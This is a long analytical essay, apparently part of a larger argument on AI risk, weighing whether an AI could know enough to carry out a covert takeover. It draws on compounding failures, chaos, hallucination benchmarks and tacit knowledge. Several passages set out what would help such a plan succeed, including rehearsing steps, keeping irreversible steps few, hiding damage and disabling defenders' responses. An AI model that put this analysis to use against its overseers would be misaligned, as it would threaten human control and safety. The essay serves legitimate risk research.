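
The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but they often share a cause. This can help the prisoner. If all twenty steps depend on one belief, such as that a certain guard is on his side, they work or fail together and his chance of success is 95%. But a shared cause can also make retries useless. If he wrongly believes that the bars are soft iron, he will break the second file just as he broke the first. If a second attempt is hopeless after half of the failures he notices, his chance of success falls from 86% to about 56%. To do better, he has to work out why the step failed.

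### Steps that allow no second attempt

The prisoner can replace a broken file, but if he jumps from the wall and breaks his leg, he can't jump again. His chance of escape depends heavily on how many of the twenty steps are like the jump:

| Steps with no retry | Chance that all twenty work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 20 | 36% |

When a plan must stay secret, retrying is dangerous even where it is physically possible, because a failure can expose the plan. A guard may hear the prisoner's file snap, for example. If one in five of the failures the prisoner notices also alerts a guard who stops the escape, his chance of escaping falls from 86% to about 73%.

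Opponents can also reduce the prisoner's chance of success by responding to what he does. After a failed attempt, the guards may move him to a stronger cell, making the next attempt less likely to work. They can also hide his failures from him, for example by leaving the driver in place after the driver has informed on him. If he noticed only half of his failures as a result, his chance of success would be about 59%.

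A takeover would have some steps that are covert, irreversible or opposed by others, and many ordinary ones, such as earning money or writing software, where a failed attempt would set the plan back little. A capable planner would rehearse the steps it could and keep the irreversible ones few. So neither 36% nor 86% is a forecast for a real plan. A sceptic who relies on compounding errors has to show that the plan has many steps the AI cannot retry, and that the AI's knowledge of those particular steps is poor.

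### The limits of working things out in advance

The computational physicist who blogs as titotal argues in *Bandgaps, Brains, and Bioweapons* (2023) that even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, often can't calculate each step of a plan accurately enough to avoid needing a second attempt. He grants that an AI can look up every law of physics that matters in everyday life, but it still has to apply those laws with limited computing power.

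His example, from his own field, is predicting a material's bandgap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have. Engineers would like to predict it because it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In principle they could do so by solving one equation, the Schrödinger equation. But electrons affect one another, so an exact solution has to give a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. With *N* electrons and *K* possible positions along each of the three dimensions of space, that makes *K*³ᴺ values. For the 28 electrons in one unit of table salt and only ten positions per dimension, the total is 10⁸⁴, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for any computer to store.

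Physicists use approximations instead. The most popular, density functional theory (DFT), works with the overall density of electrons and has to estimate how they interact. Its simplest version, LDA, treats the electrons as if they formed a uniform soup. A more careful method called GW describes the interaction better but takes much longer. Ten times as many electrons make an LDA calculation about a thousand times longer and a GW calculation about ten thousand times longer. Titotal gives rough timings for a 128-core supercomputer, ignoring fixed differences in speed between the two methods:

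| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 100 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets bandgaps wrong by a factor of two or more. The most complete version of GW is much more accurate but is still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Titotal concludes that no current method can guarantee an answer within 1% for an arbitrary material. Physicists still find the calculations useful because a rough method can rule out 90% of candidate materials and leave a few for a laboratory to make and test.

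One reply is that a superintelligence would find better approximations. Titotal answers that mathematics limits how accurate a calculation can be in a given time, and that for most problems nobody knows the limit. Some of his readers pointed to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which learned from known structures and far outperformed hand-designed methods. Titotal replied that AlphaFold shows only that the limit for proteins was higher than people had thought, and that its accuracy is closer to 90% than to 99.9%.

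Learned approximations have since improved in his own field too. He expected most machine learning there to make DFT faster but not more accurate, though he allowed that researchers might find a better estimate of how electrons interact. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft presented Skala, a neural network that supplies this estimate, trained on results from methods that require far more computation. They reported that its errors in predicting the energy needed to split small molecules into atoms were under one kilocalorie per mole, a common standard of accuracy in chemistry. Skala required about as much computation as ordinary DFT. A learned approximation can therefore be more accurate than the fast method it replaces. However, small molecules are easier to model than arbitrary crystals, so this result does not overturn his claim about bandgaps. Skala also depended on a large supply of accurate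 examples.

### Information that calculation cannot supply

Even an exact solution for silicon would describe only an ideal crystal. To describe a real piece of silicon, someone would also have to know its impurities, temperature and pressure, which can't be worked out by thought alone.

Titotal's other example is guessing a password. He imagines that he works at an AI company and has set a password of up to ten characters that keeps an AI off the internet. The AI must guess it on the first attempt, using only a week of chat with him and a month of computing time. It could do far better than chance, since people prefer some passwords to others and the chat would reveal his language and perhaps his age. But to learn more from an irritable reply, the AI would have to know whether he is an irritable person or his boss had just shouted at him. If the password is the name of his first cat, and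 a stranger named the cat before his parents got it, the chat contains almost nothing that would help the AI guess it.

One reader replied that he had tried to guess a password on about ten occasions in his life and had succeeded at the first attempt twice. His sample is tiny, and he presumably tried only when he had a good idea of the password. But an AI could also pick its targets, and it would need only one careless person with an important password. Another reader objected that the example depends mostly on restricting the AI to the chat, because a real AI might look for a flaw in the software that checks the password. Titotal agreed that this would be smarter, but said he had only wanted to show that an AI could want to do something and be unable to do it.

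### The covert plan and the easier plan

Titotal then applies his argument to a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk. In this scenario an AI secretly gets people to help it build a tiny factory, which leads by stages to a weapon that kills everyone at once. Titotal lists five things that the AI would have to model accurately, and guesses whether it could manage each within its first few tries with almost no experiments:

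| What the AI has to model | Titotal's guess |
|---|---|
| The people it has to persuade | Easy, apart from a small risk of exposure |
| The first factory | Unlikely |
| How the first factory builds a second | Not without mistakes, but they would cost little |
| The weapon | Probably not |
| The whole planet and everyone on it | Probably not |

He estimates a more than 99% chance that at least one step is beyond practical calculation. The AI could then run experiments, but these take time and leave some mistakes uncorrected, and each one gives people another chance to discover the plot.

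The table contains guesses, as titotal says himself. He also calls such steps "incomputable", but a reader pointed out that results about computational difficulty usually concern a whole class of problems. A particular problem in a hard class may be easy. For example, no known method can quickly find the shortest route through every set of cities, but the route is obvious if the cities all lie along one road.

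Other readers made a more important objection, that an adversary would look for the easiest plan, not the one a critic has refuted. Titotal partly agrees. He doubts that an AI would choose Yudkowsky's plan and does not claim to have shown that takeover is impossible. He picked the plan because Yudkowsky had presented it as a lower bound on what a powerful AI could do. But he objects to the reply that an AI would simply think of something else. He argues that someone could use the same reply to defend a refuted claim that an AI in a box could kill everyone within a minute by making a burst of gamma rays.

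That is a fair answer to anyone who is certain that some plan must work. But the claim that AI cannot cause a catastrophe covers every plan, and refuting one, even the most famous, does little to support it.

Finding the easiest plan also takes knowledge. Suppose an AI considers a hundred plans, each with a true 5% chance of success, and it sometimes estimates the chances much too high and sometimes too low. The plan it rates highest will usually be one it has badly overrated. An AI with poor knowledge therefore gains less from having many options than one with good knowledge. It may also act too soon, a possibility titotal has modelled separately.

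Timothy B. Lee has argued that inventors and generals cannot look ahead as a chess program does. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials while searching for a light-bulb filament, and battles seldom go as planned. While working on *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, an essay for his newsletter Understanding AI, Lee asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom about trial and error. Bostrom replied that a smarter designer would see more possible designs and could choose one that works even if some measurements are off, much as Lego bricks click together without anyone measuring them.

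Engineers already use robust designs to deal with uncertainty. If they do not know whether a bridge will have to carry eight tonnes or twelve, they can build it to carry twenty. In the twenty-step calculation, a robust design raises the chance of success at a step without any new knowledge about that step. Lee was not persuaded, because he thinks a good idea is a small part of an invention. The rest, in his view, takes years of work and many human helpers, who will want to know what they are working on.

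Bostrom's reply depends on whether a design that tolerates errors exists, which varies from problem to problem. It also works better for problems like building a bridge than for plans that people oppose, because an opponent such as a guard looks for weak points.

### Chaos

The limits Titotal describes come from a lack of computing power or of information that someone could in principle collect. Chaos also limits prediction, and more computing power or information would hardly change that limit. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially with time. The weather is the classic example. Simulations predict it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on past records for the same place.

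Heninger (2023) analyses a simple case in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*. A ball bounces without friction between three round bumpers, each with a radius *R* of 2 cm and at least *L* = 5 cm from the next. If two balls travel on parallel paths very close together, they hit the curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions. By the next bumper, the gap between them has grown by a factor of at least 2*L*/*R*, which is 5. A gap that starts at the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, reaches 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, after twelve bounces. By then one ball may hit a bumper in the middle while the other misses it.

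Large gains in precision add only a few predictable bounces. By the same formula, a player with a launcher accurate to a thousandth of a millimetre could predict about six bounces. Making the launcher ten thousand times more accurate, down to the width of an atom, adds only another six. Beyond that, quantum mechanics limits the precision, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its speed less certain.

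Heninger and Johnson note that people can often still predict the statistics of a chaotic system, for example that January will be colder than July. But in some systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

The human brain is the most important system for AI takeover that may be chaotic. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) considers a story in which an AI confined to a box makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice, setting off a chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. No intelligence could plan such a chain, because somewhere along it the outcome would depend on something chaotic. Where a brain behaves chaotically, even a perfect copy would stop matching the original within about a second, which rules out controlling a person by simulating every neuron. But human swindlers manipulate people without such simulations, using rules of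 thumb about what people want and fear. AI Impacts acknowledges that human behaviour is partly predictable and that an AI might find better rules of thumb than people have.

Landgrebe and Smith make a much stronger claim, that nobody can adequately model a complex system. They add that even approximate models are bound to fail, because such models drift exponentially away from reality. They distinguish between what today's technology can't do, what would break the laws of physics, and what mathematics rules out, and they say mathematics rules out adequate models of complex systems. Their standard example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of writing a program that can tell for every program whether it will eventually stop. Mathematicians have proved that no such program can exist.

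Rapaport thinks the book shows only a practical impossibility, and he points out that it offers no comparable proof. He also asks why the models must be so good. Landgrebe and Smith say that a self-driving car needs the kind of reliability that only a mathematical proof provides. Rapaport replies that human drivers don't have that kind of reliability, and that a car that had fewer serious accidents than they do would be an improvement. He further argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful, since an agent that took account of everything would be too overwhelmed to act.

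Forecast errors can grow exponentially, as the pinball example shows, which limits how long a forecast stays useful. A planner can still look again and make a new forecast. If exponential error growth made competent action impossible, it would do so for people as well. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* makes this point against arguments from chaos in general, and says a sceptic would instead have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities a planner could exploit. That would be hard to show, partly because it would imply that human science is nearly finished.

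### Control without long forecasts

Heninger explains that people get good at pinball by avoiding the parts of the table where the ball moves chaotically. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper and shoot it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers. Heninger takes this as confirmation that chaos limits how skilled a player can become.

Several commenters on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* thought its example refuted its argument. They argued that although nobody can predict the thirteenth bounce, players don't need to if they never let the ball bounce that many times. One commenter quoted a claim that professionals can keep a ball in play for days, until they tire. Another added that someone who only wanted a high score could open the machine and change the number.

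The longest comment also argues that speed, accurate prediction and force can substitute for one another. Fusion reactors, for example, have to hold a superheated gas that is extremely chaotic and would otherwise escape within milliseconds. The systems that hold it are fairly simple, but they react so fast that the gas never gets far from its last measured position.

Feedback can control a chaotic system even when the largest correction is smaller than the largest disturbance. *Partial control of chaos* (2018) shows this with the Lorenz system, a simplified model of air circulating as it warms and cools. With the settings used, the air moves chaotically for a while and then settles into a steady clockwise or anticlockwise rotation. Corrections of at most 0.055 units, applied once per cycle, prevented it from settling despite random disturbances of up to 0.080 units. This did not require predicting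 where the system would be many cycles later.

Chaotic systems are not always easy to steer. The mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control the weather with small, well-placed pushes. *The Control of Dynamical Systems* says he was mistaken to think this would work for every unstable motion, because a small push in a chaotic system often leads only to some other chaotic motion. Later methods have had more success, but *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) points out that many of the successes involve toy models like Lorenz's. It also describes simulated cyclones for which researchers could not reliably find small, effective pushes, even with a perfect model of the storm.

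Control of this kind also requires constant contact with the system being controlled. AI Impacts notes that controlling the weather would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainty built up. An AI in charge of a factory or a network could make similar adjustments because it would see the results of its actions at once. An AI that had sent instructions to a stranger and could not risk a second message would have to rely on its forecast. Chaos therefore does the most damage to a plan at steps the AI cannot retry, and little harm where it can keep watching and correcting.

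### More accurate than whom?

The escape example gives the prisoner a fixed chance of success at each step, but his chance of getting past a guard depends on how good the guard is. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) expects an AI to have little room to outperform people at tasks like forecasting the weather far ahead. She expects much more room in competitions, where an edge over the opponent helps however badly both sides play. One of titotal's readers made the same point about chess. He would expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, even though he would not expect Carlsen to play perfectly.

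The accuracy an AI needs in a takeover therefore differs from step to step. To outwit people, it only needs to understand the situation better than they do, but to build a working device, it needs knowledge accurate enough for the device to function, however little people know. If the AI's plan and the human response both go wrong, people may remain in charge because they already hold power.

Grace adds that an AI should be compared with people who have the best available tools, including AI systems without goals of their own. If both sides can consult equally good forecasts, a planner gains less from being clever. AI Impacts reports a related argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that intelligence helps most with short-term tasks, where detailed prediction is possible, and less with long-term ones, where no one can do better than follow rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite the finding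 that Swedish doctors, lawyers and economists score higher on tests of cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. If they are right, an AI running a company might do little better over the long term than a human chief executive with AI advisers.

The page gives two reasons to doubt this. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and a trade-off between the two would produce the same Swedish figures. Chaos may also narrow the gap between an AI and its human opponents, but it doesn't close it, because many things people do badly are not inherently unpredictable.

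Attackers and defenders can both use feedback, whichever side forecasts better. Defenders who check their systems every hour can undo an intrusion they failed to foresee, just as a thermostat corrects for an open window without a forecast that someone would open it. An attacker with better knowledge can still beat them by acting faster than they check, hiding the damage, or first disabling their ability to respond.

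## Whether training data can supply the knowledge

An agent that watches the results of its actions can correct some mistakes, but it has to start from some picture of the world, and an LLM gets most of its picture from text. Premise 3 holds that this text, along with the other data developers now use, cannot supply knowledge reliable enough for a catastrophic plan. Sceptics who defend the premise tend to run together four claims:

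- text contains falsehoods
- text stops at what humans already know
- much knowledge is private, or is tacit, meaning practical know-how that people have not written down or cannot
- new knowledge needs experiments

Each of these could be true while the others are false. For example, a library with no errors would still lack any trade secrets that nobody had put in it.

### Lee's argument from knowledge

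Timothy B. Lee's 2023 essay in Understanding AI relies on every claim in the list except the one about falsehoods. He starts with chess programs, which kept improving after one beat the world champion in 1997. When Lee wrote, the best program was rated about 700 points above Magnus Carlsen. Lee thinks this history has misled people. Chess has simple, fixed rules and hides nothing from the players, so a program with more computing power or a better algorithm can look further ahead and play better without learning anything new about the world. When people translate a document, invent a machine or run an organisation, their knowledge matters at least as much as how fast they think.

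Lee then imagines a physics student who learns quickly at first, because Newton, Maxwell and Einstein have already made the discoveries she is studying, and slows down once she reaches the frontier of the subject. If 20 textbooks take her to the frontier, reading 200 won't make her superhuman, because the other 180 mostly repeat what she already knows. He expects AI to level off near human performance on many tasks for the same reason. He allows that developers may find a way for LLMs to learn a topic without needing thousands of documents, but a model that learns faster from the same texts still learns only what they contain.

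To get further, the student would have to run experiments, as Edison did with his filaments. The library also lacks much of what people already know. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners would fail because the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, each of whom knows about their own shop, field or customers. Lee thinks people who fear superintelligence repeat the planners' mistake. Computing power can serve any purpose, but knowledge of French literature doesn't help anyone design a rocket. He therefore expects rocket companies to have the best AI for rockets and chip companies the best AI for chips, while armies and arms makers keep their knowledge from any rogue AI. Power would stay about as widely distributed as it is now. Lee grants that AI may eventually outdo people at almost every mental task, but he denies that a single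 system will master them all fast enough to take over.

The essay's weakest step is its inference from scattered knowledge to scattered power. Knowing French literature doesn't help anyone build rockets, but it doesn't make building them harder, and one LLM can contain both kinds of knowledge. The student's other 180 textbooks would have been more useful to her if they had been about chemistry and law. One of Lee's readers similarly argued that because academic fields are isolated from each other and careers are short, anyone who reached the frontier of every field at once could probably come up with many new ideas.

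Hayek's argument was also about efficiency. He predicted that planners would run an economy badly, not that they would lose power. The Soviet government stayed in power through some sixty years of central planning.

### How a predictor can learn truth from inconsistent text

Pretraining rewards an LLM for predicting the next fragment of text, whether the text is true or false. The LLM can still come to favour the truth, because true statements agree with one another more often than errors do. Suppose twenty people tell the police about a getaway car. Ten of them saw it and say it was green. The other ten were looking elsewhere and guess blue, grey, red and so on. Although half the witnesses are wrong, "green" is still the best prediction of the next statement.

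Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours the truth beyond how often it appears in the data. He trained small networks from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A network that only reproduced frequencies would give the correct solution exactly half of the probability, however many forms the errors took. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million adjustable numbers gave the correct solution 59%. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the figure was 49%, so the network did not favour the truth. The contrast was much the same in networks with up to 3 billion adjustable numbers. In a further test, false solutions that all followed the same rule outnumbered true ones four to one, and the network favoured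 the false solution in 90% of comparisons.

If the ten witnesses who missed the car had all agreed to say "blue", a network trained on their statements would have been no better than the police at picking out the true color. Krestnikov's networks are far smaller than commercial models, and one consistent false rule of a different kind did lose out to the truth, though he could not identify why. He also withdrew several earlier claims after finding that the usual way of measuring such preferences had exaggerated this one three- to fourfold.

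Models may also use clues about the source. *Formality is Favored* (2024) hypothesizes that a model can learn to give less weight to novels and badly spelt texts because they more often contradict the rest of its training data. According to Krestnikov, the study found that when texts conflict, models favor those with greater formality and surface quality. This preference helps models reject errors in carelessly written texts, but not in well-edited ones.

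The claim that text contains falsehoods is therefore strongest for mistakes that many people share. An AI that learned such a mistake would usually face human opponents who believed it too, unless somebody had planted the falsehood on purpose.

### Why models still state falsehoods

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (2025) prove, under fairly general assumptions, that a model trained on perfectly accurate text would still make things up. To generate only valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Apart from some usually small corrections, a pretrained model generates errors at least twice as often as it would misjudge statements in a test where half are valid and half are random errors.

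A model can learn to judge facts that follow a pattern, such as the spelling of plurals, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

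Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess, rather than say they don't know, because of how developers grade them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers train their models to do well on such tests. If they are right, much of what models confidently make up comes from an incentive that developers could change. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, a 2025 paper, states a similarly hopeful view in its title.

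A model can also make a false statement despite having the relevant knowledge. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 and the older ChatGPT often gave a wrong answer and then made false claims to justify it. When asked about its false claims separately, GPT-4 identified 87% of them as mistakes, and ChatGPT identified 67% of its own.

A covert plan would probably depend on many specific facts, such as who holds the key to a certain server room. As with birthdays, training cannot supply these reliably, but an agent can often look them up, the way Ana did with her terminal. Whether it looks them up depends on its calibration.

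### Measurements of knowledge and calibration in 2026

The AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) runs *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that penalises guessing. A model gains a point for each right answer, loses one for each wrong answer, and gets nothing if it declines to answer, so guessing raises its expected score only when the guess is more likely right than wrong. The final score runs from −100 to 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, leads the newest edition with 54. Gemini 3.1 Pro led earlier in the year with 33.

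Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) takes the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. But a model can miss a perfect score by being wrong or by declining to answer, and these have very different consequences for a plan. The published figures allow a rough calculation of each:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
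| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 56% | 2% | 42% |

The row for Gemini 4 Carbon relies on the 4.2% hallucination rate reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026). When it launched the benchmark, Artificial Analysis defined this rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. By that definition, Gemini 4 Carbon gave wrong answers to about 2% of all questions. GPT-5.5 was tested on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the comparison with it is only approximate.

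Even so, the difference is large. Gemini 4 Carbon answered about as many questions correctly as GPT-5.5 but rarely made up an answer, and about 97% of the answers it gave were right. Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly but still gave wrong answers to more than a fifth of the questions. A model can evidently become much better calibrated without learning more facts.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct demonstration. The researchers trained a model to state its confidence accurately, using only mathematics problems, then asked it about obscure facts. It got very few right, but its stated confidence tracked its accuracy about as well as that of leading models of the time did, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

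Short factual questions are easier than most real work. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports on HalluHard, a test by Swiss and German researchers that starts from 950 questions about law, medicine, research and programming, with two follow-up questions each. Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, gave false information in about 60% of cases from memory and about 30% when it could search the web. On the research questions, searching cut the share of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%, but the cited source still did not support 29.5% of claims, down from 83.9%. An agent that looks something up can therefore still misread it.

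Careless use adds to the problem. Voss cites a public tracker that had found 1,598 American court cases with AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. Some of that rise must come from more lawyers using AI, and all the lawyers who filed invented citations could have checked them first.

### Going past what people know

Lee's student cannot learn from textbooks what they don't contain, but if a computer can check her answers, she can also learn from her own attempts, as models do in reinforcement learning. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, because the results of the checks give her new information. One of Lee's readers gave the example of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself for nine hours and then beat the leading chess program.

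Subjects other than chess, which Lee could treat as a special case, also have answers that are hard to find and easy to check. In 2025 Google DeepMind presented AlphaEvolve, a system in which LLMs propose computer programs, an automatic checker scores them, and the LLMs build on the best ones. It found a way to place 593 spheres in eleven-dimensional space so that all touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Anyone can confirm the result by computing the distances between the centres. The search required no further training of the LLMs, so even a model that has stopped learning can help find something new if a checker identifies which guesses work.

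The boldest claims of this kind in 2026 are about mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September model, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and had already helped solve long-standing open problems. Only the second claim bears on Lee's argument. Solving an open problem requires going beyond human knowledge, but even a perfect test score may not, because the people who write a test generally know the answers.

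Both claims are OpenAI's account of its own product, and "helped" could mean anything from giving a useful hint to producing most of a proof. Mathematicians have two main ways to check such results. They can write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a program verifies every step and they only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem they intended to prove. Or experts can read the whole proof in ordinary prose, which may take months. A claimed theorem that has passed neither check is weak evidence that AI has gone beyond human knowledge.

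### Conjecture and criticism

The physicist David Deutsch, building on Karl Popper, argues that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising the guesses, not by getting it out of data. Astronomers had known that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly from Newton's predictions for more than fifty years before Einstein explained the drift, but their records did not contain his explanation. Some of Deutsch's followers conclude that LLMs only recombine what people have already explained, and that more data will not change this.

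If they are right, LLMs can't create explanations, more because of their design than their training data, so the objection belongs with premise 4. AlphaEvolve also looks like conjecture and criticism, since an LLM makes guesses and a program rejects most of them. A follower of Deutsch can reply that people chose the problem and wrote the checking program, and that the arrangement of spheres it found is not an explanation.

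That answer may be correct about minds, but it does little to support premise 3. A hostile AI might not need new explanations if it could use methods of hacking and persuasion that people already understand. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. Deutsch's followers use this argument against forecasts of superintelligence, but it applies equally to confident forecasts that no discovery will lead to superintelligence.

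### Learning the test instead of the world

For many tasks, no program can check the answer. Suppose a company has automated its AI research, and its models improve their successors inside a data centre with little outside contact. Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that such models would get better at their tests but not much better at anything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

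Reed's example comes from programming, where automatic checks are better than in most fields. Maintainers of real software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that the automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a widely used programming test. Checking is harder still for skills like winning elections. A model that has never faced voters could use only its own test to judge whether its successor would do better with them.

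He also suggests imagining how well LLMs would write programs if the internet had never existed. Programmers put their work online, so models could learn from it. For most other jobs, people published only descriptions and advice. Nobody has uploaded millions of complete records of people raising money from investors or negotiating with an armed group. Reed compares training on such text to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. He says more efficient learning would not help where the relevant data do not exist.

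Reed draws on Hayek here too, arguing that some information exists only once people respond to something, such as a new product, so a company cannot collect it beforehand or simulate it. When he plays the board game Twilight Imperium, for example, he spends weeks planning his strategy alone, and the other players ruin it within minutes.

Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and that some of them are guesses. His main evidence that skills don't carry over between tasks comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, which describes an engineer spending a week to fix a single observed failure. He admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than this suggests. The model that learned calibration from mathematics stayed calibrated on factual questions, which is a small piece of evidence that it sometimes does.

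More importantly for premise 3, Reed's argument applies to an AI kept apart from the world. He thinks superintelligence will come through slow and costly deployment across the economy. AI companies are already deploying their models as widely as they can, and a reader of his essay expected them to start with the industries where deployment is easiest and improve from there.

### Private and tacit knowledge

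In reply to readers of Understanding AI, Lee explained that companies rarely keep their important knowledge in one database that an AI could copy. It is scattered through the organisation in small pieces, and some of it is tacit, meaning that workers can't put it into words. An AI could question employees, but Lee thinks that if a stranger asked several of them oddly specific things, the company would notice and tell its staff to stop talking. A reader asked whether large companies had really been so good at resisting phishing, the use of fake messages to trick people into giving up secrets. Phishing can get an intruder passwords and documents, but not tacit knowledge such as the feel of a well-adjusted machine, which workers couldn't describe in a message.

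In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much LLMs help people with tasks that require tacit skills. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that together model a sensitive procedure in virology. Half, chosen at random, could use the leading LLMs and the internet, while the others could use only the internet. The participants had no teacher, but they could try each task as often as they liked.

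The main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which 5.2% of the LLM group (4 of 77) and 6.6% of the internet group (5 of 76) achieved, a difference well within chance. The LLM group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells in culture, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that LLMs made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

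The trial had too few successes to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. At the rates they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models also dated from mid-2025, and many participants made little use of them. For example, two in five never uploaded a picture to the LLM. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

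Still, their findings fit the idea that tacit skills are hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single LLM, probably because handling cells is easier to show than to describe. LLM users also lost confidence in their assistants between weeks two and eight, while people without LLMs increasingly thought they were missing out.

But the internet group's results are a problem for the sceptic. Experts had expected the cell culture task to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices in this group succeeded with videos and repeated attempts, without anyone writing the skill down for them. They still needed hands, a laboratory and several weeks, which an AI would have to get from robots or people.

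The trial measured what novices gain from an assistant, which matters most for human misuse of AI. We cannot infer from it what an AI could do with its own laboratory equipment.

### Is experience only a way of gathering data?

*Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic*, an essay on AI risk, challenges the claim that new knowledge needs experiments. It starts from rules of thumb, each of which identifies an action that tends to achieve a certain goal in a certain environment. Someone who knows how the environment works can derive the rule of thumb without practice. For example, a person who has just learned the rules of noughts and crosses can see that the centre is a good opening move before playing a game. On this view, experience is useful only because it reveals how an environment works, and any other source of the same information would do as well.

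Several commenters replied that people don't know how the environment works and need experience to find out. One of them returned to pinball, saying that an AI could learn a real table, with its worn bumpers and uneven surface, without playing thousands of games. It could film a few balls rolling across every part of the table and work out the rest, but it could not play like an expert after seeing only a photograph. The essayist agreed that sensors could replace practice, and argued that existing data might already contain more than people have extracted from them. AlphaFold, for example, extracted more from known protein structures than people had.

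Both sides accept that someone has to take measurements, but they disagree about how much past measurements already reveal. The answer differs by subject, as Lee and his readers found. One reader pointed out that engineers get a new skyscraper design right the first time, without letting prototypes fall down, because generations of builders have tested steel, concrete and foundations. Lee granted that a million fast AIs could design a rocket far sooner than people could, but said they would still have to check whether their simulation had left out something important, or whether a supplier had sent a part that didn't match its description.

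The number of experiments an AI needs therefore depends on how unfamiliar its plan is. A plan that uses only well-tested technology may need very few, while one that depends on a new kind of weapon or machine would need more. Better reasoning could reduce that number but would seldom bring it to zero.

### What a system can still learn after training

Developers usually stop adjusting an LLM's weights when they release it. A model that could then only recall what it had learned would face all four limits. An agent with a web browser, a programming tool and somewhere to keep notes is less restricted, because it can acquire knowledge that its training left out without changing its weights.

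Falsehoods limit such an agent much less than they limit a model working from memory, because it can compare sources and run code to see whether it works. These checks help only if the agent is calibrated well enough to use them, and they are least likely to correct mistaken beliefs about rare events. The agent can also go beyond what humans already know wherever it has a reliable way to test its guesses, and further training on the results would let it build on them.

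A lack of private knowledge limits any AI for as long as the owners guard that knowledge. But customers give deployed agents access to their files, code and messages, because the agents would be of little use without it. Reed argues that organisations with valuable data have far more power than they realise and should use it. Some will presumably refuse to share their data, and the armies and arms makers that Lee mentions have the best reasons to refuse.

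Tacit skills require practice. For work done on a computer, an agent that keeps learning can practise on the job, and copies of a model can pool what they learn in a way that human apprentices cannot. Reed doubts that researchers could develop a good method for such continual learning inside a data centre, because they would lack varied enough problems to test it on. Deployed agents, however, would encounter those problems in their work. For physical work, the agent would also need robots or cooperative people.

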